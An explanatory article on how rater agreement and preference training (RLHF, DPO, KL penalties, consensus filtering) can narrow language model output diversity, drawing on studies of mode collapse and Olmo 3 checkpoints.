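# Can too much consensus among preference raters narrow what a model can do?

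## How do raters' judgements shape a model, and what counts as agreement?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, in a stage called *pretraining*. The result is a *base model*, which can produce almost any kind of text but does not reliably answer questions. All later training is called *post-training*, and much of it depends on judgements about which of two answers is better. A person or model that makes these judgements is a *preference rater*.

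Developers generally want their raters to agree, because disagreement looks like noise in the data. But raters who agree too much, or who are too alike, might push a model towards a narrow set of answers and perhaps make it lose abilities that the base model had. Assessing that risk requires knowing how raters' judgements change a model and what agreement scores measure.

### From two answers to a trained model

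*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a clear example of the basic method, an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. The team began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, in this case human-written summaries. Raters then saw a post and two summaries and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons.

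The next step turns comparisons into scores. A *reward model* is a language model with an extra output that gives any answer a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 under which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

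Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. With a gap of one point, the higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of two points, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, which makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing.

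In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model that chases the score without restraint can end up with odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

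$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

In this objective, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model, usually the one that SFT produced. The second term, the *KL penalty*, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement, which also affects how much a majority's taste shapes the model. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to keep answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained and to deter the language model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

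Running all this takes several models and a great deal of sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut that does without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which each answer's original probability grows or shrinks by a factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, with a rescaling so that the total stays at one. Turn that equation around and it gives an answer's score: how much more probable the trained model makes the answer than the starting model did, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only gaps between scores, so the shared term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute straight from preference pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

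$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

*TLRS-DPO* (2026) describes the objective of direct preference optimization (DPO) as the foundation of modern preference methods. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO matches reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only under an assumption that usually goes unstated. With either method, a single scoring rule has to account for all the raters' choices.

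A small group of raters can steer a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, relied on about 40 contractors. To train the reward model, they ranked four to nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement-learning stage then used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Any consistent preference in the contractors' rankings, whether for accuracy or a matter of taste, therefore shaped answers that none of them saw.

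In post-training, developers can reward correctness directly, without raters, when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or competitive programming. They still rely on human preferences for tasks that no program can check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a large open collection of human comparisons from NVIDIA, gives the example of an engaging story.

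### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement: of the items that two raters both judged, the share on which they gave the same answer. Its flaw is that two people flipping coins will agree on half of all binary choices. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the agreement that the raters reached and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level and negative for anything worse.

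Suppose two raters agree on 72% of comparisons, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time. By chance they would agree on 50%, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.44. This means their agreement is 44% of the way from chance to perfect. A popular scale by Landis and Koch labels anything from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". These labels are only a convention, and *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses them, acknowledges that they are arbitrary.

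Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree, if one label dominates. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a model should apply a user's known preferences, two annotators checking the materials agreed 97.75% of the time on one question, but their kappa was −0.010. Both had accepted nearly everything, so their expected agreement by chance was 97.77%. Their agreement on the common case was no evidence that they would agree on the exceptions. This problem is rare in ordinary preference comparisons, because the better answer is on the left about as often as on the right.

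Graded scales require a weighted kappa. With the usual quadratic weights, a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha is more general because it works for any number of raters, even when each has judged only some of the items, as is normal in a large rater pool. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. None of these figures converts neatly into another, so a weighted kappa of 0.8 is not necessarily twice as good as a plain kappa of 0.4.

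### How often raters agree

The 72% in the example comes from Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers agreed with each other that often in the training data. The researchers agreed among themselves at a similar rate, 73% on the summaries they had judged most. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same RLHF-trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, where a model's summary was compared with a human-written one. When they discussed cases with each other, agreement reached about 95%.

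So agreement depends in good part on the pair being compared rather than on the raters. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used the same data in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to compare reward models trained at different levels of agreement. They show one pair of summaries on which 22 votes split 11 to 11, and another on which all 22 went the same way.

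Those summaries came from models that are now very old, but raters can disagree even more about newer models' answers. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, three raters agreed on 57.6% of pairwise preferences on average, with kappas between −0.02 and 0.23.

People do not fully agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and made the same choice 68% of the time. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites work in which annotators were inconsistent about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. If this inconsistency is random, it limits how often raters can agree with each other, because two raters with identical tastes would match no more often than one rater matches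 their own earlier choices. Ten participants are too few to establish 68% as the limit, and it must vary with the task, but it is clearly well below 100%.

### Where strong consensus comes from

Raw agreement on preference comparisons is usually moderate. When a dataset's raters are nearly unanimous, its makers have in most cases done something to produce that agreement.

Developers can start by choosing raters who agree with them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers ranked a set of answers themselves and favoured candidates whose rankings matched theirs, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. Stiennon and colleagues also kept labellers who passed a threshold of agreement with the researchers, and dismissed the weakest as the project went on. Selecting raters for agreement with the researchers is not quite the same as selecting them for agreement with each other. *Training language models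 to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the screened labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second, unscreened group did so 77.3% of the time.

Detailed instructions are another way to raise agreement. In OpenAI's earlier attempt at the same kind of task, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers and authors picked the same summary out of four only 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%. The 2020 team responded by managing labellers much more closely. It gave them paid training with feedback on their choices, and instructions that listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of weight, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. The labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of two-way choices. Assuming balanced choices, kappa rose from about 0.17 to 0.54, though the models and the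 task format had also changed.

Discussion can change how raters judge an individual pair. The 2020 labellers had a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls in which to talk about points of disagreement. The researchers' own 95% agreement also followed discussion, and it is hard to interpret because people who talk a comparison over may notice a factual error that one of them had missed, or one of them may simply give way.

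*Consensus filtering* keeps only the items on which all or nearly all raters agree. The best-documented case is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). At least three people scored each answer for helpfulness, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was initially 0.465. The team and its vendor then clarified the guidelines for awkward cases and added two more raters wherever the first three were far apart. They kept the three ratings closest to each other and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the rest. Kappa rose to 0.706. Finally, they dropped the samples whose remaining ratings still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the total, and kappa reached 0.791. In all, they discarded roughly half of the annotations.

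Some of that gain surely came from a clearer task. But keeping the closest three of five ratings would raise agreement even if people scored at random, and the figures do not separate the two effects. A comparison with unfiltered data gives some idea of how much filtering raises agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found a weighted kappa of 0.389 for the individual preference annotations in HelpSteer2, while Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the filtered preference version of the dataset. The two figures may not cover exactly the same pairs, but no plausible difference in coverage would explain so wide a gap. HelpSteer3-Preference reaches 0.890, which its makers attribute to strict recruitment, quality control, and the removal of outlying annotations and high-disagreement samples.

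Majority voting discards minority votes without removing the items raters disagreed on. In the 2020 data, taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, although that team usually collected only one label per comparison. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts judge each of over 5,000 pairs of long research reports and set every label by majority, so the final labels don't show where the experts disagreed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, say that developers currently train reward models to predict the majority label, and filter out or down-weight items on which raters disagree. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, call the result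 "artificial consensus".

### Consensus among judgements, raters and labels

"Too much consensus" could refer to the judgements, the raters or the labels. Raters may independently reach the same verdict on an item. The rater pool may be homogeneous, with members who share a background, a set of instructions or a taste. Or the dataset may show no disagreement because filtering and voting removed it.

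Similarity among raters and agreement in their labels can occur separately. The OpenAI researchers of 2020 were a single team with a common idea of a good summary, yet they agreed only 73% of the time. HelpSteer3-Preference drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, and its labels are close to unanimous after post-processing. In *AttuneBench*, the two raters who differed most demographically also agreed least, which may suggest that similar raters agree more, but three raters are too few to establish this.

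Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting a pool of annotators that reflects the target population and, as a separate step, releasing each annotator's own labels. Recruitment alone could achieve very little, because a developer can recruit a varied pool and then lose the variety by taking a majority vote.

### Narrow outputs and narrow abilities

"Narrow" can refer to a loss of output diversity or of capability breadth. *Output diversity* is how much a model's answers differ when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. *Capability breadth* is the range of tasks, styles and solutions the model can produce when a user asks for them or samples often enough. A model that begins every story with the same sentence has low output diversity, but its capability breadth may be unaffected if it can write a dozen other good openings on request.

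Rafailov and colleagues start from the view that the purpose of preference training is to narrow a model's outputs somewhat. A coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so it can correct them, but it should write code like that of the rare good programmer. A model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but it should not assert it in half of its answers. In both cases, developers want to narrow the model's outputs without reducing its abilities.

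Output diversity and capability breadth need different tests. To measure output diversity, researchers compare repeated answers to the same prompt. To measure capability breadth, they have to ask for the unusual answer outright or give the model many attempts at a problem. The second approach usually measures *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

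## How much do a model's outputs narrow during post-training, and at which stage?

Users of OpenAI's early models noticed the narrowing in 2022, and many blamed the wrong kind of training. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared a base model called davinci with text-davinci-002, a later model that followed instructions. Davinci's answers to the question "are bugs real?" varied widely. text-davinci-002 gave almost the same answer every time, saying that the question has no one answer, and it often gave its next word a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 had a much stronger preference for 97.

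The post called this *mode collapse*, in which a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few answers where many would do. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes less likely words more probable during sampling, made little difference at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon degenerated into nonsense. When the author rewrote parts of an answer by hand and let the model continue, it usually drifted back to nearly the same ending. Changing the prompt sometimes worked better. When the prompt imitated a Python programming session, text-davinci-002 spread its random numbers more evenly than davinci did.

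The post's original title attributed all this to RLHF. Its author added a correction after learning that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* points out that this method used the same human feedback data as RLHF. Raters therefore still influenced the model, by choosing examples for it to imitate.

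A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not show the preference for 97, and the base model's outputs were not consistently more varied than the trained models' across four prompts. Commenters disputed these small experiments. One had found text-davinci-003 far more monotonous than text-davinci-002 at writing poetry, and suggested that the post measured the wrong thing. A model can have many words to choose from at each step and still end every story the same way, for example with a wedding party.

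In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) distinguish variety in the next word from variety in finished outputs. They found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made a model's summaries less varied than supervised fine-tuning alone did.

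### Repetition in finished models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) looked for repetition on a much larger scale. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times, for a total of 125,000 answers. The sampling settings allowed a good deal of randomness.

Jiang and colleagues compared the content of answers using *sentence embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts. Texts with similar content get lists that point in similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Jiang and colleagues averaged this similarity over all pairs of answers that one model gave to one request. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to different requests scored between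 0.1 and 0.2.

Different models also wrote similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their responses formed two groups in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

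Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers exaggerate the effect. Two answers to the same request share a topic, much of their vocabulary and often a format, so they will score far above 0.2 even if their ideas differ. A fairer comparison is between two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The researchers obtained answers from 43 of the original study's models and sorted the answers by idea, once with a clustering algorithm and once with a language model. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8, depending on the sorting method.

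A score of 0.8 doesn't show that two answers say the same thing. But in *Artificial Hivemind*, pairs of answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, which leaves a good deal of repetition that a shared topic can't explain.

Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the claim that the metaphors form two clusters. They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. In 2,150 answers from the original study's models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Both sets had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones.

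That corrects the description but hardly makes the models look more varied. Much of the tail in the newer set came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. But time was a favourable example for the original argument. Schaeffer and colleagues tried twelve topics, including love, travel and the internet, and time produced the least variety within each model.

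Neither team had a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human writers might make the comparison nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but did not use the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. An October 2026 revision of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the version they criticised. It describes the two groups as regions of a two-dimensional plot, and the score for unrelated answers as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline.

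The two teams also differed over remedies. Jiang and colleagues had tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and found that 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8. In the earlier version of their paper, they concluded that the solution had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p has no proven effect on diversity and that changing the prompt is a better test. They tried five rewordings. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and it more than tripled a measure of how many directions the answers' embeddings spread in, from 13.8 to 44.8.

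The gain in ideas was less clear. Under the two strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant, and the share of answers that fitted no single idea roughly doubled. Prompting can evidently make a model give its most common idea less often, but it remains unclear whether it produces many more ideas, or good ones.

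Despite the criticism, the basic observation holds. A model asked the same open question many times tends to repeat one idea, and models from different companies often give the same one. In their own set of newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model to the same prompt, in line with the original result. But both teams studied finished models, so researchers have to compare a model with its own earlier versions to find out whether post-training caused the repetition.

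### Following one model family through training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made that comparison with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy of the model, or *checkpoint*, after each stage of training. The study covers 13 checkpoints with about seven billion parameters each. They all descend from one base model, along three routes:

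- *Think* models reason at length before answering. Their SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and then reinforcement learning followed.
- *Instruct* models answer directly. They went through the same kinds of stages, but their SFT examples came from a broader set of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- *RL-Zero* models skipped SFT and DPO. Their developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

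The reinforcement learning in the Think and Instruct routes had no KL penalty and used rewards that a program can check, so preference judgements entered at the DPO stage. At least some of the judges were GPT models.

Karouzos and colleagues gave each checkpoint prompts from 15 tasks, ranging from school mathematics to story writing, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. They removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. Their main measure of diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity:

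$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers and $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$. If all the answers have the same content, $D$ is 0. The *Vendi score*, computed from the same embeddings, estimates how many distinct answers the set effectively contains. For 16 answers, it is 1 if all are identical, 2 if they form two unrelated groups of eight identical answers, and 16 if all are unrelated.

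Averaged over the 15 tasks, $D$ fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The next table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage.

| Route | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 93% |

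In the Think route, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO another 4%. In the Instruct route, SFT removed 38% and DPO another 23%. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute the loss to different stages: DPO in storytelling, the reward stage in creative tasks and SFT in reasoning. Their own results suggest that the stage responsible depends on the training data, because the same method had very different effects in the two routes. DPO may have had little effect on the Think models because SFT had left little diversity to remove.

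The outputs narrowed in content, often without narrowing in wording. Another of the study's measures counts distinct words and short phrases, corrected for length. On story prompts, this measure rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while $D$ fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model used a wider range of phrases to tell more similar stories, so a reader who sees one story at a time would have little reason to notice the similarity.

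### Contested topics and better answers

Narrowing matters more when people's values lead them to want different answers, as they often do in the PRISM conversations used for one of the 15 tasks. On these prompts, both routes lost 78% of the base model's diversity. By the end of post-training, 16 answers amounted to about 1.6 distinct ones, compared with 4.6 for the base model.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think models' loss to their two teachers, which could not represent the range of views that value-laden questions call for. That may be right, but the results across tasks support it only weakly. The loss was just as large on XSum, which asks for very short summaries of news articles and has little to do with values. It was much smaller on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users that the study also classes as value-laden.

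A low $D$ on a contested topic also doesn't show which views have disappeared, since sixteen answers could all present the same balanced list of opinions or all take one side. To check, the researchers used a classifier that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. On PRISM, the Think models' answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, as the base model's had, while the Instruct models' answers leaned towards agreement. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of positions or incoherence.

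The post-trained models also performed much better than the base model. A language-model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Think model answered 93% correctly and the base model a little over half. Some of the measured diversity lost in post-training was therefore presumably rambling, off-topic text and wrong answers, which an embedding measure also counts.

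RL-Zero's 93% also needs careful interpretation, because on many tasks these models had changed little from the base model, so little loss of variety would be expected. In story writing, the judge preferred them to the base model only about half the time. One checkpoint, trained longer on code, is a partial exception. It solved 66.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, on a single attempt, compared with 1.6% for the base model, and its overall diversity did not fall. However, its correct programs were less varied than the base model's.

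### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

A model's diversity can fall harmlessly, as when it used to give five different wrong answers to a sum and now gives the right one every time. To separate this kind of loss from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed $D$ for all of a model's answers and again for the correct ones alone, on six tasks where a program can check the result.

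On GSM8K, diversity among all answers fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Among correct answers alone, it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050, or about 70% as much. The correct answers therefore became more alike, for instance by setting out the same solution in the same way.

The share of lost diversity that came from correct outputs varies widely by task. Karouzos and colleagues put it at 57–64% for the three mathematics tasks, slightly below the figure calculated from the final Think model's GSM8K scores. It is over 80% for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions. Calculated from their scores, it is a little over 60% for MBPP, a set of short programming problems. It is only about 10% for HumanEval, where nearly all the lost diversity came from programs that did not work.

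These percentages are rougher than they look because a model's correct answers count only on problems it solved at least twice in 16 attempts. The base model solved few HumanEval problems, so its score rests on a small and probably easy subset, while the trained models' scores cover nearly the whole test. Easy problems may allow less variety, which would mean the percentages understate the narrowing among correct programs.

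Narrowing among correct answers makes repeated sampling less useful. One common technique, majority voting, samples many answers and takes the most frequent one. With 16 samples, voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but it added only 0.4 percentage points for the Think model, which was already at 93% and had little room to improve. Comparing models with similar accuracy avoids this problem. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting added 15 points to its score, compared with 7 for the Think model.

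Voting can also lower accuracy. It did so for nearly all the models on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, because their most frequent answer was often the misconception.

### Imitation before preference

The large loss at the SFT stage may well come from imitation. A model whose SFT examples all come from two similar teachers learns to produce the narrow range of answers that those teachers give. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers who value diversity to draw their examples from more than two teachers.

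The Instruct route's apparent support for this rests on a flawed comparison, because its SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model. That Think model had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. A second round of SFT on broader data then raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks. The 38% figure for Instruct is the loss that remained after this second round.

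The recovery means that the first round had not permanently destroyed the variety. It does not show how much a base model would lose if it were trained directly on the broader data. The two sets of examples also differed in more than the number of teachers, since one contained long reasoning and the other did not. The study did not include a test that changed only the number of teachers, and it covered one model family at one size.

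Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the reasoning format was responsible by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that diversity did not recover, and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Their scores support this for mathematics and most other tasks, but summarisation is a clear exception. On Reddit posts, $D$ rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, so the format evidently mattered for this task. The summaries also got worse, so the extra variety may not have been useful.

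Even with these reservations, the timing is informative, because most of the diversity lost in both routes was gone before DPO began, and so before any preference rater had compared two answers for the model in training. This was especially true on open-ended tasks, where one might expect raters' tastes to matter most. In the Instruct route, SFT accounted for 49 points of the loss on story prompts and 65 points on PRISM, while DPO accounted for 9 and 11. DPO reduced diversity most on other tasks, removing 63% of the base model's diversity on a task that involved predicting a program's output and 53% on one of the two sets of news summaries.

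Preference training still had a substantial effect on the Instruct models. DPO removed 23 points, more than a third of the diversity that SFT had left. Preferences may also have contributed indirectly to the loss during SFT, because a model that imitates GPT-4 is imitating a model trained with RLHF. Karouzos and colleagues did not vary how much the preference raters agreed, so their results show roughly how large the effect of preference training was, but not how much of it came from consensus.

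## How could agreement among raters make outputs narrower?

Preference training can turn a modest majority preference among raters into a near-certainty in the model's answers. It can also teach the model a taste that the raters share, such as a liking for familiar text, which the model then applies wherever several answers are equally good. Both effects follow algebraically from the RLHF objective, although real training doesn't always match these predictions.

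### From a majority to a near-certainty

The argument starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, on which DPO also rests:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers, A and B:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

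The Bradley–Terry model supplies the gap between the rewards. If a share $p$ of raters prefers A, and the reward model has learned that share exactly, then $r(A) - r(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. With β = 1, the trained model has the same odds and gives A 60% of the time. With β = 0.5, the odds are 1.5 squared, or 2.25, and A's share rises to 69%. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and A's share is 98%. The table gives A's share of the trained model's answers for other splits among raters.

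| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

More agreement among raters concentrates outputs on the preferred answer at every value of β. But disagreement doesn't preserve variety by itself, because only an even split leaves the starting model's odds unchanged. With β = 0.1, any majority above about 55.5% leaves the other answer with less than a tenth of the outputs.

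The value of β matters only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The table assumes rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale. A developer who rescales the rewards before reinforcement learning would need a different β to get the same results.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, every answer that has some probability at the start keeps some at the optimum, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. This guarantee holds only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) work through a case where the penalty's weight, β, is 0.001, a value they describe as common. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward one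 ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, which no user would ever see.

### Unanimity and majority votes

When every rater prefers A, $p$ is 1 and $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is infinite. The reward model can always lower its training loss a little by widening the gap between the scores of A and B, whereas with a 60:40 split the loss is lowest at a particular finite gap. In practice the gap stays finite even when raters are unanimous, because training stops and the same weights have to score many other answers.

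Majority voting can make a split look unanimous. If the whole pool votes on many similar pairs of responses and 60% prefer the same kind of response each time, that kind wins every vote, and the labels used to train the reward model don't show that 40% of the raters disagreed.

Small panels have a much weaker effect. If a developer draws three raters at random for each pair from a pool split 60:40, A wins the vote about 65% of the time. With five raters, A wins about 68% of the time. But even a small change in the labels can matter when β is low. With β = 0.1, the three-rater vote cuts B's share of the outputs from 1.7% to 0.2%.

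### When the starting model has a preference

In practice, a starting model rarely gives both answers equally often. Suppose it gives B four times as often as A, while 60% of raters prefer A. With β = 1, the trained model gives A only 27% of the time, because the starting model's bias toward B outweighs the majority's preference for A. With β = 0.1, it gives A 94% of the time. The two answers are equally likely at a β of about 0.29. A strong KL penalty therefore preserves whatever variety the starting model had, which may have little to do with what the minority of raters wanted.

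Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat this as a bias in the method. They want the model's answers to occur in proportion to people's preferences, at least on questions with no single correct answer. Without any penalty, a model that maximises reward perfectly gives only the top-scoring answer, even if the raters split 51 to 49. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* makes the same criticism of plain reward maximisation, calling the problem "distribution collapse". With the KL penalty, the model matches the raters' shares in general only if β is 1 and the starting model gives all valid answers equal probability, which no language model does.

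In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call *preference collapse*, the starting model gives one of two answers almost no probability, and that answer still has almost none after training, whatever the raters prefer. To see how often this might happen, they generated two answers to each prompt with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting model's relative probabilities for the two answers were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread.

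That comparison probably overstates the loss of minority opinions. A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each *token*, the word fragments it reads and writes, so a longer answer is usually far less probable than a shorter one. Xiao and colleagues suggest length as a likely cause of the extreme values. An opinion can also be phrased in thousands of ways. Each phrasing may be far less probable than a particular short answer, even though together they make up a good part of what the model says.

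Their proposed correction, *preference matching*, replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability over many answers:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\,]$$

The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(r)$. Two answers that raters prefer 60:40 therefore appear in the ratio 60:40, regardless of how often the starting model gave each one. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty has this property, except those that differ only by terms that don't affect the solution.

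When the researchers applied the correction directly, the smaller model produced incoherent text. Its *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the text is, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Nearly all possible strings of words are nonsense, and a reward model that wasn't trained to score nonsense may give some of it a decent score. The researchers therefore applied the new term only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept the usual KL penalty for the rest.

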